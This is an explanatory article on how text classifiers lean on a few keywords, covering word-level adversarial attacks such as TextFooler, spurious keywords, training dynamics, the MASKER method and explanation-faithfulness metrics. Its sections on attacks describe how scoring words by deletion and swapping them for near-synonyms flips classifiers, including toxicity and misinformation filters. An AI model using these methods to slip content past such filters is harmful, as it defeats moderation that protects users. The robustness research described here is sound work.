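# Keyword dependence in text classification, and why hiding or replacing keywords affects models and people differently

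## Text classifiers, keywords and word-level attacks

Text classification is the automatic sorting of text into categories. News sites use it to file articles under sport or business, shops to tell satisfied reviews from angry ones, and forums to pick out abusive comments. The program that does the sorting, a text classifier, usually learns from examples that people have labelled. It often learns to base its decision on a few words in each text, a pattern called keyword dependence.

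Researchers study keyword dependence by hiding or replacing the few words a classifier relies on. This often changes the classifier's answer, but the change is not always a failure, because a person reading the altered text may not see the original label in it either. Sometimes the edit has removed the evidence for that label, and sometimes the new wording supports a different one.

### What goes in and what comes out

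A classifier takes a string of words and outputs a probability for each possible label, with the probabilities adding up to 1. For the review "The plot is dreadful", a sentiment classifier might return 0.97 for negative and 0.03 for positive. The most likely label is the classifier's answer, and that label's probability is the classifier's confidence.

The simplest text classifiers count words. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) starts from one that ignores word order. It multiplies each word's count by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then turns the sum s into a probability. In a four-word text, if "dreadful" has a weight of −3.5 and the other three words have weights near zero, the probability of "positive" is about 0.03.

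BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018, was first trained to predict hidden words in a large body of ordinary text. To turn it into a classifier, developers add a small output layer and fine-tune the network, which means training it further on labelled examples. BERT's representation of each word depends on the words around it, so "not" before "dreadful" can change the effect of "dreadful". A classifier that only counts single words cannot capture this interaction.

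A prompted large language model (LLM) needs no labelled examples. The user writes an instruction, such as "Analyze the sentiment of the input, and respond only positive or negative" (*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, 2026), and adds the text. The software around the model then either picks the label with the highest probability or reads the label from the model's written reply, as *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of classification, explains. Many attacks use label probabilities to guide them. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) points out that fine-tuned models expose a probability for every label, while commercial LLM interfaces typically return only an answer, or a score that users cannot compare across providers.

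A classifier that only counts words can still do well, though. Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, trained one on the words and pairs of neighbouring words in 10,000 news items, and it put 89.1% of new items under the right topic. A fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, reached 90.6%, and a prompted LLM with 27 billion parameters reached 89.0%. The gap was wider for the sentiment of Amazon reviews: 88.2% for counting, 93.5% for DistilBERT and 97.8% for the LLM. However, the LLM may well have been trained on those reviews. On a sentiment task where that was less likely, counting scored 81.7% and the LLM 73.0%. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish classifier for unsafe content, reports a similarly small gap, 0.868 against 0.911 on a scale that ends at 1, and concludes that the task is "largely lexical" on texts like those in the classifier's training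 data. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a model did much more than spot the right words.

### The tasks

Most of the research uses the same handful of public datasets. AG News is the standard one for topics. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) built it from the four largest categories of a news archive (World, Sports, Business, Science/Technology), keeping only each article's title and short description. It has 120,000 texts for training and 7,600 for testing. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the widely used attack TextFooler, gives the average length as 43 words. An invented example is "Striker out for season. The club's leading scorer tore a knee ligament in Saturday's match." Its label is Sports, and at least four of its words suggest that label.

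The task in sentiment datasets is to classify a text as positive or negative. SST-2 and MR consist of short extracts from film reviews, about 20 words each in MR, along the lines of "A warm, funny film that never outstays its welcome." Some items in SST-2 are much shorter, and one is just "a casual intelligence". IMDB has whole reviews, 215 words on average, in which the writer usually makes the same judgement several times.

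Natural language inference means classifying how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The hypothesis "A man is making music" follows from the premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage" (entailment), "The man is asleep" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "The man is famous" could be true or false (neutral). SNLI takes its sentences from image captions, and MultiNLI draws on transcribed speech, fiction and government reports. The texts are short, averaging 8 words in SNLI and 11 in MultiNLI according to Jin and colleagues. The label depends on how the two sentences relate, so no single word determines it.

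Toxicity datasets contain online comments such as "Only an idiot would write this article." Wang and Culotta use comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where up to ten people judged whether each comment was rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to drive someone out of the conversation. They labelled a comment toxic if at least 70% of its raters judged it toxic, and non-toxic if no more than 50% did. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used a single 50% threshold for a similar collection.

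### Keywords, genuine and spurious

A keyword, or cue word, is a word whose presence strongly affects a classifier's decision. A human reader has to judge whether it should. A genuine keyword is one that a competent reader would also treat as evidence for the label, such as "dreadful" in a film review. A spurious keyword is associated with a label in the training data but isn't evidence for it.

Wang and Culotta found both kinds when they fitted a word-counting classifier to the MR sentences. The words with the strongest positive weights included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg". The surname of the action star Steven Seagal had a stronger negative weight than the word "failure". To tell the two kinds apart, they ask whether one would expect the word, all else being equal, to be a determining factor in the label. Replacing "refreshing" with "rare" in "it's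 refreshing to see a movie that" may well change the label, while replacing Spielberg's name with another director's does not. People find this fairly easy to judge, and two annotators who sorted words by this test agreed on about 96% of them.

Whether a keyword is spurious depends on the task. "Spielberg" is a spurious sign of praise, but a good reason to file an article under film news.

Spurious keywords often do not lower a classifier's test scores, because the test texts come from the same source as the training texts and contain the same coincidences. They can cause errors on texts that lack those coincidences. In a toy case from Chew and colleagues, every training review that mentions "performances" happens to be favourable, so the classifier marks "lackluster performances" as positive. In toxicity data, the names of ethnic groups can become spurious keywords because abusive comments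 often target those groups. A classifier may then flag harmless comments that mention them.

Genuine keywords can also mislead. In *NEPSEE*, a sentiment benchmark of Nepali political tweets, Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026) describe a bitter message about girls who died without justice. The writer could not bring themselves to offer Children's Day wishes and directed them at the prime minister instead. Both human annotators labelled the message negative, but a fine-tuned BERT-type model labelled it positive in all three training runs because of the words of greeting. Those words normally indicate goodwill, and a reader has to follow the whole sentence to see that they don't here.

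### Deleting, masking and substituting

Deleting, masking and replacing a keyword are different operations, but accounts of attacks often don't distinguish them clearly. Deleting "dreadful" from "The plot is dreadful" leaves "The plot is", with nothing to mark where the word was. Masking it gives "The plot is [MASK]", which keeps the word's position but hides its identity. Replacing it with another word, usually a supposed synonym, gives "The plot is awful".

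Masking, deleting and replacing words produce very different texts for a reader. A mask shows that a word is missing, but a deletion may not. Removing "not" from "The food was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning. A replacement word that fits the sentence also leaves no sign of the change. Masking has an advantage for BERT because its original training included filling in masked words. The masking rate is the share of a text's words that are hidden, so a rate of 30% hides about 13 words in an average AG News item and 6 in an average MR sentence.

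A word-level attack is an automatic search for word substitutions that make a classifier change a correct decision. Most such attacks delete or mask words only to find out which ones matter. TextFooler, for instance, deletes each word in turn and records its importance score, which is how far the model's confidence in its label falls without that word. If the confidence in "negative" is 0.97 with "dreadful" and 0.55 without it, the score is 0.42. TextFooler then restores the text and looks for substitutes for the high-scoring words, so the final text contains no gaps. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists a few exceptions, in which the attack's output has words added or removed.

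*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a black-box attacker as someone who can submit texts and see the results but cannot look inside the model. Scoring words by deletion suits this kind of attacker. A white-box attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate each word's influence directly.

### When a changed answer is a mistake

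A successful attack produces an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model go wrong. The idea became prominent in work on images, where an attacker can change the pixels in a picture of a panda so slightly that it looks the same as before, but the classifier labels it "gibbon". The correct label is clearly still "panda". In text, changing the words may also change the correct label because, as Morris and colleagues observe, two different strings of words are never indistinguishable.

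In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) write f(x) for the model's answer to a text x and O(x) for the right answer. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example of the usual kind if the model's answer changes, f(x′) ≠ f(x), while the right answer stays the same, O(x′) = O(x). A program can easily check whether the model's answer changed, but checking that the right answer stayed the same takes a human reader. Attacks normally use an automatic measure of similarity in meaning instead. Texts with the same meaning usually have the same label, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where swapping "why" for "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer.

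The review "The plot is dreadful" shows what can happen to the right answer when its one keyword changes.

| Altered review | A reader's label | If the classifier now answers "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| The plot is awful. | Negative, as before | It is wrong, and the text is an adversarial example |
| The plot is [MASK]. | Impossible to say | It has guessed, and a reader could do no better |
| The plot is awesome. | Positive | It is right |

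Only the swap to "awful" meets the premise. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, state as a rule that an altered text is not an adversarial example if human annotators give it another label or cannot decide on one. The outcome also depends on the rest of the text. If the reviewer had added "I walked out after an hour", the label would have been clear even with "dreadful" masked.

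Replacing words can reverse a text's meaning by accident when a supposed synonym isn't one. Morris and colleagues reproduce a TextFooler example in which a film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". The attack made the ride "baffling" and "sappy", and it counted as a success because BERT's classification changed from positive to negative, though many readers would also call the altered version negative. The same problem occurs when people choose the replacements. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), only 58% of the human-made alterations that fooled the classifier kept the original sentiment.

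Other researchers edit text so that the correct label changes. Kaushik and colleagues made the smallest edits that would do this, and Gardner and colleagues argued that the resulting pairs show where the true boundary between labels lies. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) reviews this work. A model fails on such a pair when it keeps its original answer. Chen and colleagues call these examples "obstinate" and the usual kind "fickle", and they found that making a model more robust to one kind can make it less robust to the other. When they trained BERT on MultiNLI to ignore synonym swaps, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but that of attacks using opposites rose from 56% to 63%. These figures assume that replacing a word with its opposite changes the label, which is not always true. For example, "The weather is great, we should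 go out and have fun" supports a hypothesis about outdoor activities just as well with "bad" in place of "great".

### The usual scores

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test texts right, and an attack then makes it fail on 720 of those 900. The attack success rate is the share of previously correct texts that the model gets wrong after the attack, which is 80% here. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the model still classifies correctly, which is 18%.

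Both numbers depend on how good the search was, since a weak attack makes any model look robust. A robustness certificate avoids this problem by guaranteeing that no change of up to d words alters the classifier's decision, however the change is found. The guarantee may be statistical. Zeng and colleagues estimate theirs from thousands of randomly masked copies of each text and set it to hold with 95% confidence. Under this definition, though, a certificate for even one word also covers swapping "dreadful" for "awesome", which should change the decision.

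None of these scores accounts for how people read the altered texts. Label preservation is the share of altered texts to which human readers still give the original label. If readers do so for 540 of the 720 texts in the example, label preservation is 75%, and the model has made a demonstrable mistake on 60% of the texts it used to get right, not 80%. In the other 180 cases, readers no longer give the original label, so the model's new answer may be correct.

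## Why training puts most of the weight on a few words

Keyword dependence appears even in Naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers, whose arithmetic is short enough to work through by hand.

### Adding up the evidence

A naive Bayes classifier learns by counting. If "wonderful" occurs in 200 of 10,000 positive reviews and in 10 of 10,000 negative ones, it is 20 times likelier in a positive review, and the classifier stores that ratio. For a new review, the program takes the odds of positive to negative in the training data (the prior odds) and multiplies them by the ratio for each word. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

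log [P(positive | text) / P(negative | text)] = log [P(positive) / P(negative)] + Σ log [P(word | positive) / P(word | negative)]

Wang and Culotta's word-counting classifier also adds up a weight for each word. Naive Bayes calculates each weight separately, as if the words in reviews of the same kind occurred independently. It is called naive because words often occur together, as "waste" and "time" do.

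Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the prior odds are even. A new review has one word that is 20 times as likely to appear in positive reviews as in negative ones, and 18 others that are each 1.05 times as likely. The strong word adds about 3.00 to the natural log of the odds that the review is positive. Each weak word adds about 0.05, and all 18 together add 0.88.

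| Review | Sum of weights | Odds of positive | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 words | 3.87 | 48 to 1 | 98% |
| Strong word deleted | 0.88 | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
| Strong word replaced by one 2.5 times likelier in negative reviews | −0.04 | 0.96 to 1 | 49% |

The strong word supplies 77% of the total. Without it, the classifier still predicts "positive", though much less confidently, so deleting the word wouldn't count as a successful attack. An attack would succeed if it replaced the word with one moderately associated with negative reviews.

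Most words in a review, such as "the", "film" and "with", rightly get small weights because they are about as common in praise as in complaints. But a spurious keyword such as "spielberg" can get as high a ratio as a genuine one such as "wonderful", because the ratio depends only on how often each word appears in praise and in complaints.

### Why networks that can use context may not

BERT can represent how words affect each other, but many test items don't require this. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the words in sentences that BERT-type models had classified correctly. On SST-2, the models still classified 84% of the shuffled sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A shuffled version of "the film's performances are thrilling" was still classified as positive, with a confidence of 1.00. The polarity of a single prominent word predicted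 the whole sentence's label at least 60% of the time.

Shuffling keeps all the words, so the experiment shows that the models made little use of word order, not that they relied on one word. A person could probably guess the sentiment of many shuffled reviews too. The results for pairs of texts are more surprising, because the models kept 83% of their correct answers on whether two questions had the same meaning, and 76% on RTE, a small inference dataset, even though one text in each pair was shuffled. They fell to chance only on a test of grammar.

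Training puts most of the weight on a few words partly because, once a model has learned one strong word, learning another barely reduces its loss. Training a classifier usually means reducing the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. In the 19-word review, the weak words alone give p = 0.71 and a loss of 0.35. Learning the strong word cuts the loss to 0.02. If the review had a second, equally strong word, learning it too would cut the loss to 0.001. The first strong word therefore lowers the loss by 0.33 and the second by only 0.02. Each example's effect on the weights also shrinks, because it is proportional to 1 − p, which falls from 0.29 to 0.02 once the model has learned the first strong word.

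*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. It analyses a class in which every example contains one feature and only some contain another. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly, even though both are perfectly reliable. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves, for a simplified network, that making one feature stronger can weaken the network's response to another. In a small example with two classes of points on a plane, shifting the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes made a network rely on horizontal position and ignore vertical position. Longer training and the usual methods against overfitting didn't change this.

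Training also picks up simple features before complicated ones. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this for a two-layer network and a label that depends on two inputs in combination. Negation is similar, since "good" is positive without "not" and negative with it, and "bad" is the reverse. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the adjective nor the "not" predicts the label by itself. LaBonte and Muthukumar add a third input that usually agrees with the label but does not determine it.

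The network learns this third input first, exponentially fast, and this suppresses the true rule. It ends up right on nearly every example where the third input agrees with the label and wrong on nearly all the exceptions. This happens even with roughly enough data to learn the rule if the third input were absent. However, the proof covers an extreme case in which the exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. Preliminary evidence from LaBonte and Muthukumar suggests that when exceptions remain a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the spurious one.

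Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, looked for the same pattern in real text. They ranked the words in MultiNLI by how often and how strongly they are associated with a label. The top 5% were largely function words, negations, numbers and punctuation. In 25% of the training examples, the word that contributed most to BERT's answer came from this group, and this rose to 66% when they counted the top three words. These words are very common, so some of the overlap would arise by chance.

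Du and colleagues also compared each model's state after one pass through the data with its final state, and concluded that models pick up such words very early. But during that first pass they kept BERT fixed and trained only the layers on top of it, so the comparison can't show how quickly BERT would have learned these words in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Whether one word should ever predict the label

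Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single word should predict the label in a real test of language understanding. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent speaker wouldn't classify a review on that word alone. They require p(y | xᵢ), the probability of label y given that word i is present, to be the same for every label (1/2 with two labels, 1/3 with three), and call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. Any word that makes some labels more likely than others counts as spurious. This definition is much broader than one that covers only words a reader wouldn't treat as evidence, and it includes even "dreadful" in film reviews.

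Real datasets don't meet the condition because people don't write or select texts evenly. Gardner and colleagues model this as a person who draws examples from a balanced supply. Whenever "amazing" appears with a negative label, the person discards the example with probability r and draws again. Among the examples kept that contain "amazing", the share with a positive label is 1/(2 − r), which is one half if r is 0 and two thirds if r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the bias but makes it easier to detect.

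Their statistical test measures how far a word departs from even shares:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. Suppose a dataset has three labels, so that p₀ is one third, and 40% of a word's occurrences are labeled contradiction. If the word occurs 90 times, z is 1.3, which could easily be chance, but if it occurs 9,000 times, z is 13.4. For SNLI, the threshold for z is about 5 because the test has to allow for the dataset's 28,000 different words.

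A very large number of SNLI words exceeded the test's threshold. Some are obvious, such as "nobody", which nearly always appears with the contradiction label. Others are ordinary words only slightly associated with one label, including "for" and "to" (neutral) and "there" and "near" (entailment). The test describes only the data, and *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows that a classifier may not use every such correlation.

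Gardner and colleagues therefore also tested models on single words with no other text. For each label, they compared the 50 words most associated with it against the 50 least associated. In a model trained on SNLI, the label's probability was higher for the first group by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. In a model trained on RTE, which has about a hundredth of the data, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the effect may differ inside a full sentence.

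Editing texts to change their labels doesn't necessarily remove the associations between words and labels. According to one analysis, edits should change the label about half the time. Edits to BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, came close to that rate, and most of the associations disappeared. Every edit to the IMDB reviews changed the label, and the associations were no weaker than before. One likely reason is that swapping "amazing" for "awful" or "positive" for "negative" produces another text whose label can be predicted from one word.

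In sentiment classification, the competency argument applies equally to "amazing" and "spielberg", which seems wrong. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to sort reviews accurately, but they object to treating the resulting score as a measure of understanding. Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the two kinds of word still differ. In a dataset where most reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive review. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a criticism. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

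Eisenstein also uses a toy grammar to show how demanding the condition is. For "delicious" to be uncorrelated with a review's label, "wasn't delicious" would have to be as common in negative reviews as "was delicious" is in positive ones. For the verb to be uncorrelated too, reviewers would have to use negation exactly half the time, whatever their opinion. Hardly any real dataset is like this, so almost every word correlates with the label to some degree. Statistics alone can't identify which correlations are harmful. That takes knowledge of the task, such as knowing that the sentiment of a film review shouldn't depend on who acts in the film.

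This objection is even stronger for topic classification. A word like "midfielder" is part of what makes a news item a sports item, and a collection in which it was equally common under Business would not resemble the news. The competency argument works best for inference, because neither "nobody" nor "near" can determine by itself how two sentences relate.

A program can partly sort genuine keywords from spurious ones. Wang and Culotta's program looks for pairs of sentences with nearly the same context but a different word, and checks whether their labels differ. It needed 200 to 300 words that people had already sorted. Its AUROC was between 66% and 82%. AUROC is the chance that the program ranks a random genuine keyword above a random spurious one, and guessing gives 50%.

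### BERT and argument comprehension

An early experiment with BERT shows how well a model can score by relying on spurious keywords, even on a task that seems to need reasoning. Each item has a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and the model has to pick the assumption under which the reason supports the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reports that BERT's best run got 77% of the items right, three points below the average for untrained people, and that the median of its 20 runs was 71%.

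The word "not" was a useful clue. In 64% of the items, only one of the two assumptions contained it, and that assumption was the right one 61% of the time. Common words such as "is" and "do" were weaker clues. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the assumptions alone, its best run still reached 71% accuracy, even though the task makes no sense without the claim and reason.

They then built a test set without these clues. For every item, they added a copy with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so each word was equally common in right and wrong assumptions. BERT's best run fell to 53%, and its average was 50%, the same as guessing.

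The mirrored test is stronger evidence than the run on assumptions alone, which only proves that the clues were enough for a high score. It shows that BERT had learned little else that worked on these items. BERT had 1,210 training examples, and the finding does not carry over to the much larger models that followed.

### MASKER: training a model to use the other words

*MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) proposed a training method to reduce keyword dependence, because keywords can mislead a classifier on texts unlike its training data. A classifier that recognises news about the company Apple by its name may also accept "I ate an apple this morning", and may miss an item that mentions Tim Cook but not the company.

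The method first chooses keywords, ten times as many as there are classes. One option is to pick words that are common in one class but absent from most others. On Amazon reviews, this selected odd words such as "305" and "forerunner". The other option uses attention, the numbers inside a BERT-type network that determine how much each word contributes to the network's representation of the text. Moon and colleagues first fine-tune a model in the ordinary way, so that it develops the usual dependence on keywords, and then add up the attention on each word across the training texts. This selected more informative words, such as "watch" and "chips".

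Next, the program masks each keyword in a training text with probability 0.5, and the network has to predict the missing words. For example, "The plot is dreadful and I left early" might become "The plot is [MASK] and I left early". To recover "dreadful", the network has to use the part about leaving early. The loss for this step is called L_MKR, for masked keyword reconstruction.

The program also does the reverse. It keeps the keywords and masks each of the other words with a probability of 0.9, which might leave only "dreadful" visible. The network should now be unsure, so training penalises confident answers. This loss, L_MER (masked entropy regularisation), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between equal probabilities for all labels and the network's actual probabilities. With two labels, an output of 0.5 and 0.5 costs nothing, while 0.97 and 0.03 costs about 1.08. The total loss is

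L = L_CE + λ_MKR · L_MKR + λ_MER · L_MER

where L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The two λ values set the weight of the extra terms and are small, at 0.001 or less.

The penalty on confidence applies equally to genuine and spurious keywords. A reader who could see only "dreadful" in a film review could reasonably answer "negative", but the penalty pushes the network towards even odds. At such a low weight, the penalty barely changed accuracy on texts like the training data.

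One test was whether a model's confidence drops on unfamiliar texts, so that a program can flag them. AUROC is the chance that a familiar text gets a higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. For BERT trained on newsgroup posts, AUROC rose from 87.0% to 98.6% with film reviews from SST-2 as the unfamiliar texts, but only from 85.4% to 87.0% with Amazon reviews.

The other test measured sentiment accuracy on reviews from a new source. The table gives the results for BERT, including a variant that treats randomly chosen words as keywords and uses only the confidence penalty.

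| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary BERT | Random words, confidence penalty only | Full MASKER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food reviews | SST-2 | 67.6% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Food reviews | IMDB | 77.3% | 84.6% | 85.6% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 85.7% | 87.2% | 88.4% |
| SST-2 | Food reviews | 87.6% | 85.9% | 89.2% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 85.9% | 86.8% | 88.0% |
| IMDB | Food reviews | 92.9% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

MASKER helped most in the two cases where ordinary BERT did worst. But a variant that used random words instead of keywords gave nearly all of the same improvement, so the gains are weak evidence that dependence on particular keywords had caused the errors. Training the network not to answer confidently from fragments may help regardless of which words the fragments contain. The choice of words mattered more in the last row, where the random variant did worse than ordinary BERT, and in detecting unfamiliar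 texts. When some product categories of the Amazon reviews were treated as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar, the full method had an AUROC of 85.5%, compared with 81.5% for the random variant.

### What later work found

Later comparisons were less favourable to MASKER. *Pseudo-OOD training for robust language models* (Sundararaman, Mehta and Carin, 2022) tested it on three sets of requests to dialogue systems. The simplest strong competitor was a distance score, which measures how far BERT's representation of a text lies from its representations of the training texts. The distance score had AUROCs of 76.9%, 73.1% and 99.5%, compared with 71.5%, 68.2% and 87.0% for MASKER. Combining the two gave 79.4%, 73.0% and 99.4%, so most of MASKER's deficit came from using the top label's probability as the measure of confidence.

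Misinformation is a harder case, because new campaigns bring new keywords. Suprem, Ferreira and Pu (2023), in *Continuously Reliable Detection of New-Normal Misinformation*, trained classifiers on one collection of COVID-19 misinformation at a time and tested them on others. MASKER's accuracy ranged from 49% to 63% across five training collections, and on two of them it was below the 55% of a model with no fine-tuning. Their method, UFIT, chooses keywords separately for each cluster of similar texts and reached 56% to 86%. UFIT also smooths the model's internal representations, so its higher accuracy can't be attributed to keyword choice alone.

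*The Efficiency of Pre-training with Objective Masking in Pseudo Labeling* (2025) applies a related idea before fine-tuning and presents examples in which the model made better use of context. The examples come from texts that this model classified correctly and two comparison models misclassified, so they illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

A more recent method leaves the keywords visible and penalises the network for relying on them. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, flag the quarter of words in each text that most influence the loss, and train the network to reduce that influence. They trained on three sources of text, tested on a fourth, and measured the gap in F1, a score that combines false alarms and missed cases. With tweets as the new source, the gap was 0.244, compared with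 0.261 when they picked words at random, but results varied by about 0.02 between runs. For film, product and hotel reviews, picking words at random worked about as well. Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025), in *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, also report gains from masking random words during training.

Masking words in too many training examples can worsen a classifier's results. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) varied the share of training examples that contained masks. A share of 30% gave the best results on unaltered texts, and 50% gave the best results on altered ones. According to the paper, masking suppresses spurious correlations, but too much of it also removes words that are real evidence for the label.

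## How dependence on keywords is measured

The simplest measure of how much a classifier depends on a word is the importance score, also known as the leave-one-out score. If f(x) is the confidence for text x, and x₋ᵢ is the same text without word i, the score is

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)

A word's score is negative if deleting the word makes the model more confident, as might happen with "slow" in a favourable review. Calculating the scores takes one extra run of the classifier per word.

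### Keywords that back each other up

A low score doesn't prove that the classifier ignores a word. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age", which a BERT classifier rates as positive. Deleting any one word left the classifier's confidence at 1.0, so by this measure no word in the review matters to it.

Deleting words one at a time can understate how much a classifier depends on them together. Suppose that in a word-counting classifier, two words each add 4 to the log-odds that a review is positive, and the other words add nothing. With both words present, the log-odds are 8 and the probability of "positive" is 0.9997. Deleting one of them reduces the log-odds to 4 and the probability to 0.982, so each word's score, the drop in probability, is only 0.018. The two scores add up to about 0.035, but deleting both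 words lowers the probability by 0.50, to 0.5.

Pham and colleagues measure changes in the log odds instead of the probability. In this example, each word would then get its full score of 4. But a network can also learn to output "positive" whenever either of two words appears. If both appear, deleting only one changes neither the probability nor the log odds.

Deleting a single word generally had little effect in these experiments. On average, it lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on film-review sentences, 4.9 on SNLI pairs, and 1.1 on a reading test with texts of about 300 words. Deleting around half the words at random lowered accuracy by 16, 26 and 18 points, respectively. But the single-word averages include deletions of words such as "the" and "of", so a few words could still matter a great deal.

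A model may be right to change its answer when a single word is deleted. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes two women drinking and smoking at a bar, and the hypothesis is that two women are at a bar. Of 18 deletions, only removing "women" from the premise changed BERT's answer, from entailment to neutral. The new answer is reasonable because a reader can no longer tell from the premise who was there.

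### Removing the important words, or keeping only those

Removing several important words at once gets around the problem of keywords that back each other up. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, proposed two such tests. Let r be the set of words that supposedly matter, and m(x) the model's probability for its original answer. Then

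comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means the model becomes much less confident without the chosen words. A low sufficiency value is good, because it means the model is almost as confident with only the chosen words as with the whole text.

Suppose a classifier is 98% confident that "The plot is dreadful and I left early" is negative. Its confidence is 90% without "dreadful" and 97% with only "dreadful". Comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence when the word is removed, is 0.08, which suggests that the word hardly matters. Sufficiency, the drop when only the word is kept, is 0.01, which means that the word would have been enough. A word can be enough to support an answer without being necessary, because the model could have reached the same answer from other words. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across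 languages, recommends reading the two scores together for this reason.

Many methods rank words by importance but set no cutoff for how many count as important. DeYoung and colleagues therefore computed each score for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. They compared three ranking methods against a random order. LIME repeatedly deletes random sets of words and fits a simple weighted sum to the classifier's outputs. The gradient method measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's numerical representation, and the attention method uses the network's attention weights. The table gives their results for film reviews, which average 774 words or word pieces, and for SNLI pairs, which average 16.

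| Ranking | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | SNLI: comprehensiveness | SNLI: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random order | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

In the film reviews, the words that LIME ranked highest were nearly enough by themselves to support the model's prediction, yet the model stayed fairly confident without them. One would expect this of long reviews that repeat the same judgement. In the SNLI pairs, the model lost much of its confidence both when it saw only the highest-ranked words and when those words were removed. The label there depends on two sentences, so a few words from them are rarely enough to determine it. The pairs are also so short that 5% of one is less than one word, which makes some loss of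 confidence inevitable.

A low comprehensiveness score may also mean that the ranking missed the words that matter. There are too many possible word sets for a program to try them all. Hase, Xie and Bansal compared several search methods, giving each the same amount of computation. Only a method that starts from several sets and improves each step by step consistently beat trying random sets. Its comprehensiveness was up to 17 points higher than that of the next best method. Published scores for LIME and similar methods can therefore understate how much a model depends on a few words.

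The two tests can also rank words differently. Suppose a classifier is 99% confident that "Superb, wonderful and never dull" is positive. Removing "superb" lowers its confidence to 98%, but removing "never" lowers it to 80%, so "never" has the higher comprehensiveness. The confidence is 97% when only "superb" is visible and 30% when only "never" is, so "superb" does better on sufficiency. Both rankings are correct, because "never" is needed to negate "dull", while "superb" is enough by itself but can be removed with little effect when "wonderful" remains.

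Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of three common tests. The third test, infidelity, is the mean squared error from using the sum of the words' importance values to predict how the output will change when the text is altered. In the word-counting example above, the leave-one-out scores predict that deleting both words will lower the output by 0.035, but it actually falls by 0.50, so infidelity would expose the problem. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because they measure different properties of an explanation, not because some of them measure badly. Anyone who uses one of these tests has to justify the choice by what the explanation is for.

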